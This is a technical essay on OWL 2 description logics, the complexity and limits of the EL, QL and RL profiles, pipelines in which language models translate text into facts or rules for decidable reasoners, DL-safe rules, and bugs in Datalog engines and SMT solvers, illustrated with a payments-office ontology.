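### OWL 2 DL and OWL 2 Full

OWL 2 DL corresponds to a description logic called SROIQ, which extends ALC. Gaggl, Rudolph and Schweizer (2015), in *Bound Your Models! How to Make OWL an ASP Modeling Language*, set out its constructors. They include inverse relations, limits on numbers, classes that list their members (such as {mira, omar}), and a way to describe things related to themselves, such as an agent that supervises itself. SROIQ also has axioms about chains of relations. An example from *Putting Perspective into OWL [sic]* (2025) is

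friendOf ∘ enemyOf ⊑ enemyOf,

which means that a friend of someone's enemy is also that person's enemy. These chains are expensive. The first version of OWL allowed only chains that make a relation transitive, and its satisfiability problem is NExpTime-complete. With general chains the problem becomes N2ExpTime-complete.

Some of SROIQ's restrictions limit which axioms may occur together, such as the ban, described in the previous section, on rules like "at most three superiors" when "superior" is transitive. OWL 2 Full lacks this ban, so the tiling proof applies to it and no algorithm can decide every entailment. Keeping transitive relations out of number limits is enough to stop them from making OWL 2 DL undecidable, but it is not enough for every richer language. *Concrete Domains Meet Expressive Cardinality Restrictions in Description Logics* (2025) considers a logic whose numerical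 conditions can compare sets of successors, as in "more of the supervisors are employees than contractors". Adding transitive relations makes that logic undecidable even if they never appear in the numerical conditions.

Reports differ on how well OWL 2 DL performs in practice. Gaggl and colleagues write that people consider it usable because the worst cases would be very artificial. Balhoff and Mungall, who work with large biological ontologies, find that reasoning in the full language is often infeasible at that scale. Both can be right, because an ontology can be too big for a program to handle even when it is far from the worst case for its size.

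Even a complete OWL 2 DL reasoner can miss conclusions that its users expect, because OWL allows a domain to contain infinitely many things. Suppose every account forwards money to an audited account, and no account receives money from more than one account. If a bank has n accounts, they must forward money to n different audited accounts, so every account is audited. An OWL reasoner will not draw this conclusion, because if there were infinitely many accounts, some could be unaudited.

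Gaggl and colleagues often found that people who model practical problems in OWL have a fixed set of individuals in mind. They therefore proposed considering only situations that contain exactly the individuals named in the ontology. Satisfiability is then NP-complete. A writer can get the same effect in ordinary OWL by adding axioms that list all the individuals and make them distinct. But existing reasoners performed poorly with these axioms despite the lower worst-case complexity, so Gaggl and colleagues translated the ontologies for another kind of solver.

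### One ontology in three profiles

The payments office can show what each profile leaves out. As before, Teller is a payment agent and Mira supervises Teller. Now Omar supervises Mira, and there is a second payment agent, Cashier, with no recorded supervisor. All three profiles accept these facts. They differ on the general axioms:

| Axiom | EL | QL | RL | A conclusion that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
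| PaymentAgent ⊑ SoftwareAgent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Teller is a software agent |
| SoftwareAgent ⊑ ∃hasSupervisor.⊤ | Yes | Yes | No | Cashier has a supervisor |
| PaymentAgent ⊑ ∀hasSupervisor.Employee | No | No | Yes | Mira is an employee |
| hasSupervisor ⊑ hasSuperior | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mira is Teller's superior |
| hasSuperior ∘ hasSuperior ⊑ hasSuperior | Yes | No | Yes | Omar is Teller's superior |
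| Employee ⊑ Permanent ⊔ Contractor | No | No | No | Mira is insured |
| Permanent ⊑ Insured and Contractor ⊑ Insured | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mira is insured |

OWL 2 DL accepts the whole table. No profile accepts both "every software agent has a supervisor" and "every supervisor of a payment agent is an employee". All three therefore lose the conclusion that every payment agent has a supervisor who is an employee, which is probably what the company most wants from its rules. In EL, a writer can restore it by stating it directly:

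PaymentAgent ⊑ ∃hasSupervisor.Employee.

It still does not follow that Mira is an employee, because Teller might have a second supervisor who is one.

### EL and saturation

The logic EL builds concepts from class names using only ⊤, ⊓ and ∃r.C. The OWL profile based on it, OWL 2 EL, adds ⊥, facts about individuals, inclusions between relations, and chains of relations, among other things. It excludes ¬, ⊔, ∀, inverse relations and cardinality restrictions.

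EL's main task is classification, which means working out which classes are subclasses of which others. A saturation algorithm derives inclusions from the axioms until it finds nothing new. Kazakov, Krötzsch and Simančík, in *The Incredible ELK*, describe the rules behind ELK, a widely used EL reasoner. Four of them are enough to show the idea:

- Start with C ⊑ C for each concept C.
- From C ⊑ D and an axiom D ⊑ E, derive C ⊑ E.
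- From E ⊑ ∃r.C and C ⊑ D, derive E ⊑ ∃r.D.
- From C ⊑ ∃r.D and an axiom r ⊑ s, derive C ⊑ ∃s.D.

In the payments office, the algorithm starts with PaymentAgent ⊑ PaymentAgent. The first two axioms in the table then give PaymentAgent ⊑ SoftwareAgent and PaymentAgent ⊑ ∃hasSupervisor.⊤. Since every supervisor is a superior, the last rule gives PaymentAgent ⊑ ∃hasSuperior.⊤. The algorithm considers only concepts that occur in the ontology. With m concepts and k relations, there are at most m² inclusions of the form C ⊑ D and km² of the form C ⊑ ∃r.D, so the algorithm finishes in polynomial time.

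A reasoner's speed depends on its method as well as on the polynomial bound. SNOMED CT has about 300,000 concepts, and Kazakov and colleagues calculate that testing every pair for inclusion, at a millisecond per test, would take about 25,000 hours. Only about 5 million inclusions hold, less than 0.01% of the possible ones. A tableau reasoner tests a doubtful inclusion by trying to build a counterexample, while saturation spends no time on inclusions that do not hold. ELK, which uses saturation, classified SNOMED CT in as little as 5 seconds on a four-core computer. Tableau reasoners have shortcuts that avoid many of the tests, but when Kazakov and colleagues wrote, none of them could classify the EL version of OpenGALEN, a medical ontology with about 23,000 concepts, while every EL reasoner could.

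SNOMED CT gets this speed by using a less expressive language. SNOMED International's *Feature overview* explains that ∀, ⊔ and ¬ are often desirable for defining medical content. The organization excludes them because reasoning in OWL 2 DL would take too long, both when it prepares a release and when hospital software compares expressions at run time. SNOMED CT authors have to work around the missing features.

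Kazakov and colleagues point out that plain EL, without ⊥, cannot express a contradiction. A satisfiability test on a plain EL ontology therefore always passes, however many mistakes the ontology contains. SNOMED CT also excludes axioms that define two classes as having no members in common, so a reasoner cannot use them to detect that someone has put a disease in the wrong class.

### QL and query rewriting

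W3C designed QL for applications with very large amounts of data, where answering queries is the most important task. It is based on DL-Lite, a family of description logics. QL allows inclusions between classes and between relations, classes with no common members, inverse relations, and statements that every member of a class has at least one successor. It excludes ∀, ⊔, transitive relations, chains of relations, and limits on the number of successors.

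A QL reasoner can leave the data in an ordinary database. It uses the axioms to rewrite each query, and the database answers the rewritten query. Suppose a user asks which individuals have a superior. The rewritten query asks for every x that meets at least one of these conditions:

- The data contain hasSuperior(x, y) for some y.
- The data contain hasSupervisor(x, y) for some y.
- The data list x as a software agent.
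- The data list x as a payment agent.

The last condition matches Cashier, even though the data do not name anyone above Cashier. The rewriting depends only on the query and the axioms, so it stays the same even if someone adds a million agents to the data.

This method explains some of the exclusions. If "superior" were transitive, answering a query about Teller's superiors would require looking for a recorded superior, a superior's superior, and so on without limit. No single first-order query can do that. Artale and colleagues show that allowing transitivity therefore means a first-order rewriting is no longer guaranteed. The same is true of allowing statements that two names denote the same individual.

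An "at most one" restriction is also a problem, because OWL allows two names to denote the same individual. If each agent has at most one owner and the data list two owners for Teller, the two names must denote the same person. Merging them may force other merges, and a fixed set of lookups cannot find them all.

### RL and rules

RL is for deriving facts about large numbers of named individuals. A reasoner can turn its axioms into if-then rules. The axiom about supervisors of payment agents becomes:

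if PaymentAgent(x) and hasSupervisor(x, y), then Employee(y).

The program applies the rules to the recorded facts, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. It derives from the facts about Teller and Mira that Mira is an employee. With n individuals, there are at most n facts for each class and n² for each relation, so the process takes polynomial time for a fixed set of axioms.

RL allows inverse relations, transitive relations and "at most one". It does not allow "every software agent has a supervisor", because a rule for that axiom would have to create a supervisor when none is recorded, and the program could go on creating them forever.

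Some constructors are legal on only one side of an RL axiom. A union is legal on the left, as in (Permanent ⊔ Contractor) ⊑ Insured, because the axiom splits into two ordinary rules. RL forbids a union on the right, as in Employee ⊑ Permanent ⊔ Contractor, because the program would have to consider two cases. EL forbids unions on both sides, so an EL validator rejects the first axiom, although it accepts the two separate axioms that mean the same thing.

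### Why two fast profiles can make a slow language

Each axiom in the payments ontology belongs to at least one profile, except "every employee is permanent or a contractor". However, a reasoner that accepts axioms from two profiles cannot remain fast in the worst case.

Take EL and the axiom about supervisors of payment agents, PaymentAgent ⊑ ∀hasSupervisor.Employee. Using hasSupervisor⁻ for the inverse of hasSupervisor, an equivalent axiom is

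∃hasSupervisor⁻.PaymentAgent ⊑ Employee,

which means that whoever supervises a payment agent is an employee. Apart from the inverse relation, everything in it belongs to EL. But de Haan (2018), in *A Parameterized Complexity View on Description Logic Reasoning*, reports that in EL with inverse relations it is ExpTime-complete to decide whether an individual belongs to a concept. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for that problem.

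Inverse relations let information flow back along a relation. In EL, what follows about an unnamed supervisor depends only on the class the axioms assign to that supervisor, so the algorithm needs just one entry for each class. With inverses, it also depends on whom the supervisor supervises. For example, a payment agent's supervisor must be an employee, but another software agent's supervisor need not be. The algorithm may therefore need separate entries for different combinations of classes, and n classes have 2ⁿ combinations.

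The union of any two of the three OWL profiles is intractable. QL and RL both allow a writer to declare that "supervises" is the inverse of "has supervisor", and EL axioms can then use "supervises" like any other relation. Combining EL with either profile therefore gives a language at least as hard as EL with inverses. When QL and RL are combined, QL supplies "has at least one" and inclusions between relations, and RL supplies "at most one". Artale and colleagues proved that satisfiability is ExpTime-complete in a small DL-Lite logic with all of these features, although it is tractable if the logic has only one of relation inclusions and "at most one".

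For EL with inverses, de Haan gives a time bound that is exponential in the size of the general axioms but only polynomial in the number of facts. Reasoning might therefore still be practical for a company with thirty axioms and a million facts. Inverses also make other tasks harder, such as checking whether new axioms in an ontology change any conclusions that use only the old terms. This problem is ExpTime-complete in EL, and *Conservative Extensions in Horn Description Logics with Inverse Roles* (2020) shows that it becomes 2ExpTime-complete when inverses are added.

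Whelk, Balhoff and Mungall's reasoner, accepts nearly all axioms from both EL and RL. It applies EL's rules to classes, but RL's rules for ∀ and inverse relations only to named individuals. It can therefore derive that Mira is an employee. The rules that Balhoff and Mungall describe would not derive that Cashier has a supervisor who is an employee, because that supervisor has no name. Biologists who have a huge vocabulary and many recorded individuals may reasonably accept missing such conclusions in exchange for speed, but anyone writing a safety check would need to know about the gap.

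### What tools do with an axiom outside the profile

Reasoners built for one profile, such as QuONTO, typically reject the whole file if any of it falls outside that profile, according to *Completeness Guarantees for Incomplete Ontology Reasoners* (Cuenca Grau, Motik and colleagues, 2014). Others accept every OWL 2 ontology but use fast methods that miss some answers. The paper's examples include Jena, Sesame, Oracle's reasoner and OWLim, which the BBC used for its 2010 World Cup website.

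When ELK encounters an axiom it does not support, it skips the axiom and continues. In *ELK does not support $x. Axiom ignored* (2014), a thread on ELK's discussion list, a new user asked about many warnings containing the words "Axiom ignored". The warning quoted in the post concerned an unnamed individual of the kind OWL files use when they declare several individuals to be different. Kazakov replied that unnamed individuals are outside the EL profile and suggested naming them, but warned that this might have side effects. The user tried it and reported that the problem seemed to be gone. The lack of warnings showed only that ELK now accepted the axiom, not that it treated the individuals as different.

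If a sound reasoner drops an axiom, everything it derives still follows from the full ontology. This is because every situation that satisfies the full ontology also satisfies the remaining axioms. A "yes" is therefore still correct, but a "no" may be wrong because the tool dropped an axiom needed for the conclusion. Dropping an axiom can also remove a contradiction, so that an inconsistent ontology passes a consistency check.

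The program described earlier pays unless it can derive that a payment is forbidden. Suppose agents may not pay their own superiors, and Teller requests a payment to Omar. With the full ontology, the reasoner derives that Omar is Teller's superior, and the program blocks the payment. If someone replaces the reasoner with a QL tool that skips the axiom making "superior" transitive, the tool cannot derive this, and the program makes the payment. There may be no visible sign of the change, except perhaps a line in a log.

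A program that acts only on a "yes" fails more safely. If it pays only when it can derive that Mira is an employee, an EL tool that skips the relevant axiom will make it refuse legitimate payments, and somebody will complain. But some prohibitions are hard to rewrite this way. The program could require proof that Omar is not Teller's superior only if the ontology had axioms that imply such negative conclusions.

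A program can catch many of these problems before reasoning starts. Abicht (2023) reports in *OWL Reasoners still useable in 2023* that the OWL API, a Java library for handling ontologies, includes validators for the profiles. But an ontology that passes the validator may still use features that a particular reasoner doesn't support. According to the Live Ontologies Project's *ELK Reasoner* page, ELK implements only a fragment of OWL 2 EL, and Balhoff and Mungall note that it lacks complete support for relations from a thing to itself. A safety check should therefore also treat any "ignored" warning as an error and stop. The choice of other reasoners is also limited, since only 25 of the 73 that Abicht examined were both usable and maintained.

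Cuenca Grau and colleagues found a way to guarantee that some incomplete reasoners will find every answer to a given query under a given ontology, whatever the facts. When a finite rewriting of the query exists, as in QL, they turn the rewriting into a finite set of tests. For the query about who has a superior, the four conditions become four sets of one fact each: hasSuperior(a, b), hasSupervisor(a, b), SoftwareAgent(a) and PaymentAgent(a). Any data implying that someone has a superior must contain a copy of one of these sets, perhaps with a and b as the same individual. A reasoner that returns a in all four tests will therefore find every answer to this query, provided that its answers do not depend on the names of individuals and that it never loses an answer when someone adds facts or merges two individuals.

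A tool that skips "every software agent has a supervisor" fails the last two tests. In experiments with well-known reasoners, Cuenca Grau and colleagues could guarantee complete answers for many queries, and when a reasoner was incomplete, they could often produce a small set of facts on which it missed answers. For some ontologies and queries, no finite set of tests can guarantee complete answers. Any guarantee also covers only the ontology and query tested, so developers have to repeat the procedure whenever either changes.

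## Connecting a decidable reasoner to a language model

A reasoner works from axioms and facts that someone has to write, and most of a company's knowledge is in emails, contracts and policy documents. A language model can read these, but its conclusions are not guaranteed to follow from them. Many research systems therefore use the model to translate the text into axioms and facts, and use a reasoner to draw the conclusions.

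### From text to verdict

The usual pipeline has five steps:

1. A program gives the model a text, a question, and a list of the class and relation names it may use.
2. The model writes facts, and in some systems rules, in a formal language.
3. An ordinary program checks the syntax, names and types. If it finds an error, it can return the message to the model for another attempt.
4. A decidable reasoner works out whether the conclusion follows from the facts and rules.
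5. Another ordinary program turns the result into a verdict, such as "pay" or "refuse".

Suppose the text is "Teller's supervisor asked Nadia, a customer, to resend the invoice". If the model leaves out a bracket or invents a relation name, step 3 catches the mistake. If the model writes hasSupervisor(nadia, teller), a type checker can reject the fact, provided that Nadia is declared to be a person and the vocabulary allows only software agents to have supervisors. An OWL reasoner given the axiom "whatever has a supervisor is a software agent" would instead conclude that Nadia is a software agent. It would report a contradiction only if the ontology also stated that no person is a software agent.

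The model might also write hasSupervisor(teller, nadia), which is well formed and has the right types, but is false. Every supervisor of a payment agent is an employee, so the reasoner correctly derives that Nadia is an employee.

If the reasoner is correct, a "yes" means that the conclusion follows from the formal facts and rules, and a "no" means that it does not. This does not rule out errors in translating the text into those facts and rules. The chance of an error grows with the number of facts. If a verdict depends on 20 facts and the model translates each one correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all 20 right only about 67% of the time.

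### People write the rules

In the most cautious arrangement, experts write the rules and the model only extracts facts. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, tested it on three tasks. One was to recognize hearsay, which US courts generally exclude as evidence. Their rule is

Statement(s) ∧ OutOfCourtStatement(s) ∧ hasAssertion(s, a) ∧ introducedForLegalIssue(s, l) ∧ provesTruthOfAssertion(s, l) → Hearsay(s).

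A statement is hearsay if someone made it out of court and a party offers it to prove that what it asserts is true. If a witness testifies that Susan said Tom was in town, and the point is to prove that Tom was in town, the testimony is hearsay. Testimony that Arthur said something in English is not hearsay if the point is to prove that he knew English, because it doesn't matter what he said.

The other tasks were to decide whether a scientific abstract describes applying a given method to a given problem, and whether a claim about who may join a clinical trial follows from the trial's criteria. Each task had 94 test cases. Sadowski and Chudziak ran eleven models in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and used the OWL reasoner Pellet to apply the rules. The table gives averages over all models and tasks. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that were right, recall is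 the share of true cases that got a "yes", and F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers after seeing four or five examples | 78.4% | 85.3% | 69.0% | 75.2% |
| Model reasons step by step, then answers | 77.6% | 85.7% | 68.2% | 74.1% |
| Model extracts facts, reasoner decides | 80.0% | 79.4% | 84.7% | 79.8% |
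| Model extracts facts, model decides | 73.6% | 77.7% | 71.2% | 70.1% |

The pipeline's F1 was 4.6 points higher than that of the model with examples, a statistically significant difference. Accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, because the pipeline found more of the true cases but also raised more false alarms. When the tasks were considered separately, only the one about scientific methods showed a significant gain in F1.

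The last two rows of the table help separate extraction errors from reasoning errors, because both methods use the same instructions for extracting facts. On hearsay, replacing the reasoner with the model made almost no difference (75.9% against 75.2%), so most of the errors probably came from extraction. On clinical trials, the reasoner's advantage was about 20 points. Sadowski and Chudziak take this as evidence that symbolic reasoning helps even when the rules are simple.

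But the clinical rule requires hardly any reasoning. Its main condition is that the claim "follows from the premise", which is almost the question itself, and the model supplies the answer. The reasoner only kept the model from reversing that answer in a second call. A one-line program could have done the same, since all three rules are lists of conditions joined by "and". The experiment is good evidence for taking the final step away from the model, but it does not test whether an expressive logic is useful.

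The arrangement also needs a task that can be solved with rules. In another test, the pipeline diagnosed respiratory infections from symptoms with an F1 of 0.145, compared with 0.979 for the model given examples. The model extracted the symptoms correctly, according to Sadowski and Chudziak, but the same symptoms can fit several diseases, so no rule about symptoms alone gives the right diagnosis.

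### The model writes the rules as well

Writing rules by hand is slow, so other systems use a model to write them too. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 translate each written policy once into an answer set program, a set of rules that can include defaults. For each query, a second model fills in a form with the relevant facts, without seeing the policy. The solver Clingo then replaces the variables in the rules with particular values, which leaves a problem in propositional logic, and computes the decision.

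They tested four policies: an airline's baggage fees, US income tax, the salary rules of the National Basketball Association (NBA), and a workplace conduct policy. Each policy had 300 queries, except the NBA rules, which had 216. In the table, the first number is the share of exactly correct answers when the model had the whole policy in its prompt and no worked example. The second is the pipeline's share, with the same model extracting facts.

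| Model | Baggage | Tax | NBA | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.38 → 1.00 | 0.07 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.48 | 0.95 → 0.96 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.02 → 0.31 | 0.39 → 0.50 | 0.96 → 0.94 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.01 → 0.97 | 0.00 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.49 | 0.96 → 0.97 |
| Granite-4.1 8B | 0.01 → 0.61 | 0.00 → 0.31 | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.96 → 0.93 |

Almost all the errors in the baggage column are extraction errors. GPT-OSS scored 1.00 with the same rules, so the rules must be right for practically all the test queries, and the other models' mistakes must lie in the facts they extracted. Granite, for example, recorded a flight from Wuhan to Portland as a domestic US route, so the solver computed a total of $2,249 instead of $2,314.

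The tax column suggests the opposite problem. All four models scored 0.31 overall, with identical scores at each of three levels of difficulty (0.58, 0.28 and 0.07). Models of such different sizes are unlikely to make the same number of extraction errors at every level, so the rules themselves are probably wrong or incomplete for most of the queries. Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translated policies. Better extraction would not help, because the solver would still apply the faulty rules.

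They also reworded each query in six ways, for instance by adding distracting details or a frustrated tone. The pipeline's scores barely changed, but the models working from the prompt got none of the reworded tax queries right. The solver always gives the same output for the same facts, so rewording can only cause errors in the extraction step.

However, the baselines were weak. The models' direct answers to the tax questions averaged 28 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), too short to include written working. The pipeline also used rules from a much stronger model, and Nair and colleagues did not test that model on the queries directly. The advantage over a strong model that reasons at length could be much smaller. On the conduct policy there was no consistent advantage, because deciding whether a message describes misconduct is nearly the whole task. For example, Granite flagged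 a reminder that vaping before meetings is against the rules, as if the writer had admitted to vaping.

Translation can also expose ambiguity in a policy. For 94 of the 300 baggage queries, the rules allowed two or three different totals, depending on which bag counted as the free one. Nair and colleagues added an instruction to choose the lowest total, but that is a policy decision that someone at the airline should make.

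When a model translates a policy once, a person can review the rules before anyone relies on them. Other systems write new rules for every problem, which makes such a review impractical. In *SymbolLKG* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.3-70B turns a problem into a graph of facts, rules and constraints, and then into code for a solver. If the code fails to run, the system returns the error message to the model, which tries again up to three times. The system averaged 78.7% on five sets of logic problems, against 74.5% for an earlier pipeline called Logic-LM and 69.6% for a model reasoning step by step in ordinary language. It did worse than Logic-LM on two sets, which Fan and colleagues attribute to Logic-LM's prompts being written specially for each set.

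Error messages help only with code that does not run. If the text reads "every manager who travels must register" and the model writes a rule that every manager must travel and register, the solver will accept the rule without an error. Fan and colleagues call this the translation bottleneck. The same problem arises in *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), where a model writes both facts and constraints about an AI agent's actions for an SMT solver to check. The reported improvement over language-model judges averages 16.6%, but the reference verdicts came from a vote of three language models, one of which was also a judge in the tests.

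### The model supplies truth values

In a third arrangement, the reasoner queries the model about individual statements as they come up, rather than having it translate a text in advance. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues built such a system on the tableau method in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2026). When an atomic statement such as Nonaddictive(valium) appears, the program prompts the model separately for whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it.

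| Verifies | Refutes | What the pair of answers represents |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The statement is true |
| No | Yes | The statement is false |
| Yes | Yes | The model contradicts itself |
| No | No | The model does not know |

The third row would ruin an ordinary reasoner, because contradictory premises entail everything in classical logic. If the model contradicted itself about Valium, the reasoner could derive that Teller may pay anyone any amount. Allen and colleagues therefore use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything. It keeps track of verification and refutation separately:

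- "Not A" is verified when A is refuted, and refuted when A is verified.
- "A and B" is verified when both are verified, and refuted when either is refuted.

A conclusion follows if it is verified whenever the premises are. Suppose the model both verifies and refutes A, but refutes B without verifying it. Then "A and not A" is verified and B is not, so B does not follow from the contradiction.

The drawback is that some familiar inferences fail. For example, "Mira or Omar approved the payment" and "Mira did not approve it" no longer imply that Omar did. If the model both verifies and refutes "Mira approved it", it verifies both premises even if nothing supports the claim about Omar.

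The logic already had a sound and complete tableau method, and Allen and colleagues prove that it remains so when a model supplies the truth values. An interpretation in this logic is any assignment of such pairs to the atomic statements. A model's answers might change from one call to the next, so the program stores the first answer about each statement and reuses it, and the stored answers form an interpretation. Soundness holds for every interpretation, including ones with contradictory pairs, so it holds for this one. Completeness also requires that every interpretation could be the contents of such a store, which is true because someone could fill the store with the required values in advance. The interpretations that a store can hold therefore allow exactly the same inferences as interpretations in general, and the old method finds them all.

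The proof does not depend on the quality of the answers, so it would still hold if the program tossed two coins for each statement and stored the results. A false but consistent answer has the same effect as a false statement in any other knowledge base.

Allen and colleagues tested the quality of the answers with six models from 2024 and 2025, on 400 items from each of two sets of factual questions, GPQA and SimpleQA. With the three larger models, asking both questions gave F1 scores of 0.70 and 0.74, against 0.63 and 0.66 for asking once whether the item was true. But the system gave a definite answer to only about 59% and 58% of the items, and its scores exclude the rest, while the baseline had to answer every item. Some of the improvement may therefore come from skipping hard questions, and a better test would let the baseline skip the same number. The larger models contradicted themselves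 on about 30% of the items.

Allen and colleagues also built a medical example with 28 rules and 200 facts about drugs, and deliberately included false rules, such as one saying that opioids are not addictive. The program derived 712 more statements and found 92 conflicts between them and the model's answers, including one for each of the 25 opioids. Many of the conflicts therefore come from a single false rule, which a person could correct. The false rules were obviously wrong, so the example does not show how well the method would find subtle errors.

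Deriving the 712 statements took 0.006 seconds, and checking them with the model took 463 seconds. Fan and colleagues found that calls to the model took over 99% of the time on their logic problems. In systems of this size, speed depends much more on the number of questions to the model than on the complexity of the logic.

### When extra rules undo decidability

A pipeline guarantees an answer only if the whole formal input stays inside a decidable language. *SymbolLKG* does not always meet this condition, because one of the three solvers it chooses among, Prover9, works in full first-order logic and can run forever. Adding rules to an ontology is a more common way to lose the guarantee.

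OWL 2 DL can mostly describe only tree-shaped patterns, so it has trouble with conditions that form a triangle. Suppose the payments office wants to flag any payment whose approver is related to the person who receives it:

approvedBy(p, x) ∧ paidTo(p, y) ∧ relatedTo(x, y) → Suspect(p).

The Semantic Web Rule Language (SWRL), which Sadowski and Chudziak used, adds rules of this kind to OWL. As *The Semantic Web Rule Language Expressiveness Extensions* (2019) explains, unrestricted rules cost the combined language its decidability. One rule is enough to describe the infinite grid of the tiling problem. Let the ontology require every point to have a point to its right and a point above it, and add

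right(x, y) ∧ up(y, z) ∧ up(x, w) → right(w, z).

Here y is to the right of x, z is above y, and w is above x. The rule puts z to the right of w, which closes the square. The rule starts from one row of points and links the points above them into another row, and so on upward. ALC can already express the tile-matching conditions, so, as in the earlier proof, no reasoner can give the right answer in every case.

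The usual remedy is to apply the rules only to individuals named in the knowledge base. Sikos (2016), in *A Novel Approach to Multimedia Ontology Engineering for Automated Reasoning*, gives the formal condition: a rule is DL-safe if each of its variables occurs in some condition whose predicate does not belong to the ontology. A writer can add a predicate O, state O(mira), O(omar) and so on for every name, and add O(p), O(x) and O(y) to the conditions of the rule about suspect payments. When a language model writes the rules, a program can check for these conditions or add them.

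With n names, a rule with k variables has nᵏ instances, each about particular individuals. For example:

if approvedBy(payment17, omar), paidTo(payment17, nadia) and relatedTo(omar, nadia), then Suspect(payment17).

A program could in principle try every assignment of true or false to the facts in these instances and use the OWL reasoner to test which assignments are consistent with the ontology. The search ends because there are finitely many assignments. In the tiling example, the rule no longer applies to the unnamed points that the ontology requires, so the squares need not close. *Embedding Non-Ground Logic Programs into Autoepistemic Logic for Knowledge Base Combination* (2008) cites the general result that OWL DL with DL-safe rules is decidable.

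The restriction loses some conclusions. Suppose an auditor knows that a relative of Nadia approved payment 17, but not which relative. OWL can record this:

(∃approvedBy.∃relatedTo.{nadia})(payment17) and paidTo(payment17, nadia).

In every situation where these facts are true, someone related to Nadia approved the payment, so the unrestricted rule entails that payment 17 is suspect. The DL-safe rule does not, because the approver may be someone the knowledge base does not name. If the office pays whenever it cannot derive "suspect", the payment goes through.

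The auditor can fix this case by inventing a name, such as approver17, for the unknown person and recording the two relations separately. The DL-safe rule then applies. A language model that extracts facts can do the same whenever a text mentions "someone". This fix does not work for general axioms such as "every agent has a supervisor, who is also an agent", which may require infinitely many individuals.

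A weaker restriction, called weak DL-safety, recovers the lost conclusion without inventing names. Only the variables in a rule's conclusion must stand for named individuals. In this rule the only such variable is p, so x can be the unknown approver. But the reasoner must now check whether a pattern of unnamed individuals exists in every situation, which is a database-style query. *Learning Onto-Relational Rules with Inductive Logic Programming* (2012) notes that the decidability of the combination then depends on whether a problem about such queries is decidable for the description logic in question.

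Answering conjunctive queries may be undecidable even in a logic where other reasoning is fast. Rudolph and Glimm (2014), in *Nominals, Inverses, Counting, and Conjunctive Queries*, give the example of EL++, an extension of EL in which standard reasoning takes polynomial time but unrestricted chains of relations make answering these queries undecidable. They also report that two reasoners, KAON2 and RacerPro, let the variables in a query stand only for named individuals. This turns each query into a series of ordinary tests but, as with DL-safe rules, loses conclusions that depend on unnamed individuals.

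### A planner that consults an ontology

A system that plans actions needs to know how each action changes the world, but adding actions to an ontology language can create undecidable problems. *Planning with OWL-DL Ontologies* (John and Koopmann, 2024) avoids this by keeping the planner and the reasoner separate. The system has no language model, but it shows how another program can use a full OWL DL reasoner without becoming part of the logic.

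The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. It works with a fixed list of objects and treats any fact missing from the current state as false. The ontology contains background knowledge that the actions never change. An interface turns some of the planner's facts into ontology facts and lets the planner use the answers to certain ontology queries.

In their example, a robot stacks blocks. The ontology contains the information that this type of robot can hold two blocks, and that its hands are full when it does. The planner needs to know when the robot's hands are full, but has no rule for it. Before planning starts, the system uses the reasoner to find every minimal set of facts that would make the conclusion follow. With three blocks it obtains this rule:

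fullHands(robot) if the robot holds A and B, or A and C, or B and C.

The system adds such rules to the planning problem, along with one that detects states that contradict the ontology, and excludes plans that pass through those states. An ordinary planner can then solve the problem without calling the reasoner again. John and Koopmann prove that the rewritten problem has the same plans as the original.

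Earlier methods translated the ontology's axioms directly into planning rules, which limited them to weaker logics. The most capable one accepts only Horn logics, which exclude "or" in conclusions and cannot express "a robot can carry at most five objects". The new method accepts anything the OWL reasoner accepts, but it has to find the relevant sets of facts again for each problem, and there can be a great many. For a two-handed robot and ten blocks, the rule above would need 45 cases.

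John and Koopmann tried their method on 116 problems, with a limit of 30 minutes each. The basic version solved 46, and a version that reuses an explanation for all objects in the same position solved 78. Of the 95 problems that the older method for Horn logics could express, the older method solved 81 and the new one solved 64. But on 21 problems about inspecting underwater pipes, the new method solved 19 and the older one 14. The new method's reasoning before planning took longer, but it produced rules simple enough for the planner to examine about 140,000 states a second instead of 9,000.

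## Checking a reasoner's answers with certificates

Even if the language is decidable, the reasoner in any of these systems may have bugs that make its verdict wrong.

Datalog is one of the simplest useful rule languages. Its rules work like those of the RL profile, so applying them repeatedly must eventually stop. Yet Zhang, Wang and Rigger (2024), in *Finding Cross-rule Optimization Bugs in Datalog Engines*, found 30 bugs in four mature Datalog engines. Thirteen were logic bugs, which produce wrong results without warning. In one test, a network had links from node 0 to node 1 and from node 1 to itself, and the program had to find every node from which one can follow two links in a row. Both nodes qualify, but the engine CozoDB returned only node 1 because of a mistake in its version of a standard method for speeding up recursive rules. Zhang and colleagues caught such errors by running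 the rules one at a time, so that the engine could not optimize across them, and comparing the results with those of the normal run.

SMT solvers, which test whether formulas about things such as numbers, strings and sets can be satisfied, also have bugs. In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) used a language model to write programs that generate test formulas, and found 43 confirmed bugs in two leading solvers, Z3 and cvc5. Developers have fixed 40 of them. Testing continues to find bugs in other reasoners too, and *E Graph Based Metamorphic Testing for Datalog Engines* (2026) describes a new one in the Datalog engine FlowLog.

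Developers can prove a reasoner correct, or test it against a proved model, as the developers of the permission language Cedar do. But Tantow, Gerlach and colleagues write in *Verifying Datalog Reasoning with Lean* that the few Datalog engines with correctness proofs cannot yet handle inputs as large as optimized engines can. The researchers leave the optimized engine unverified and require a certificate for each answer.

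### Finding a proof and checking one

A program searching for a proof has to work out which premises to combine, perhaps out of millions. A checker given the proof only has to confirm that each step follows from premises or earlier steps by one of a fixed list of rules. Since a proof has finitely many steps, the check always ends, even in full first-order logic, where the search for a proof may run forever.

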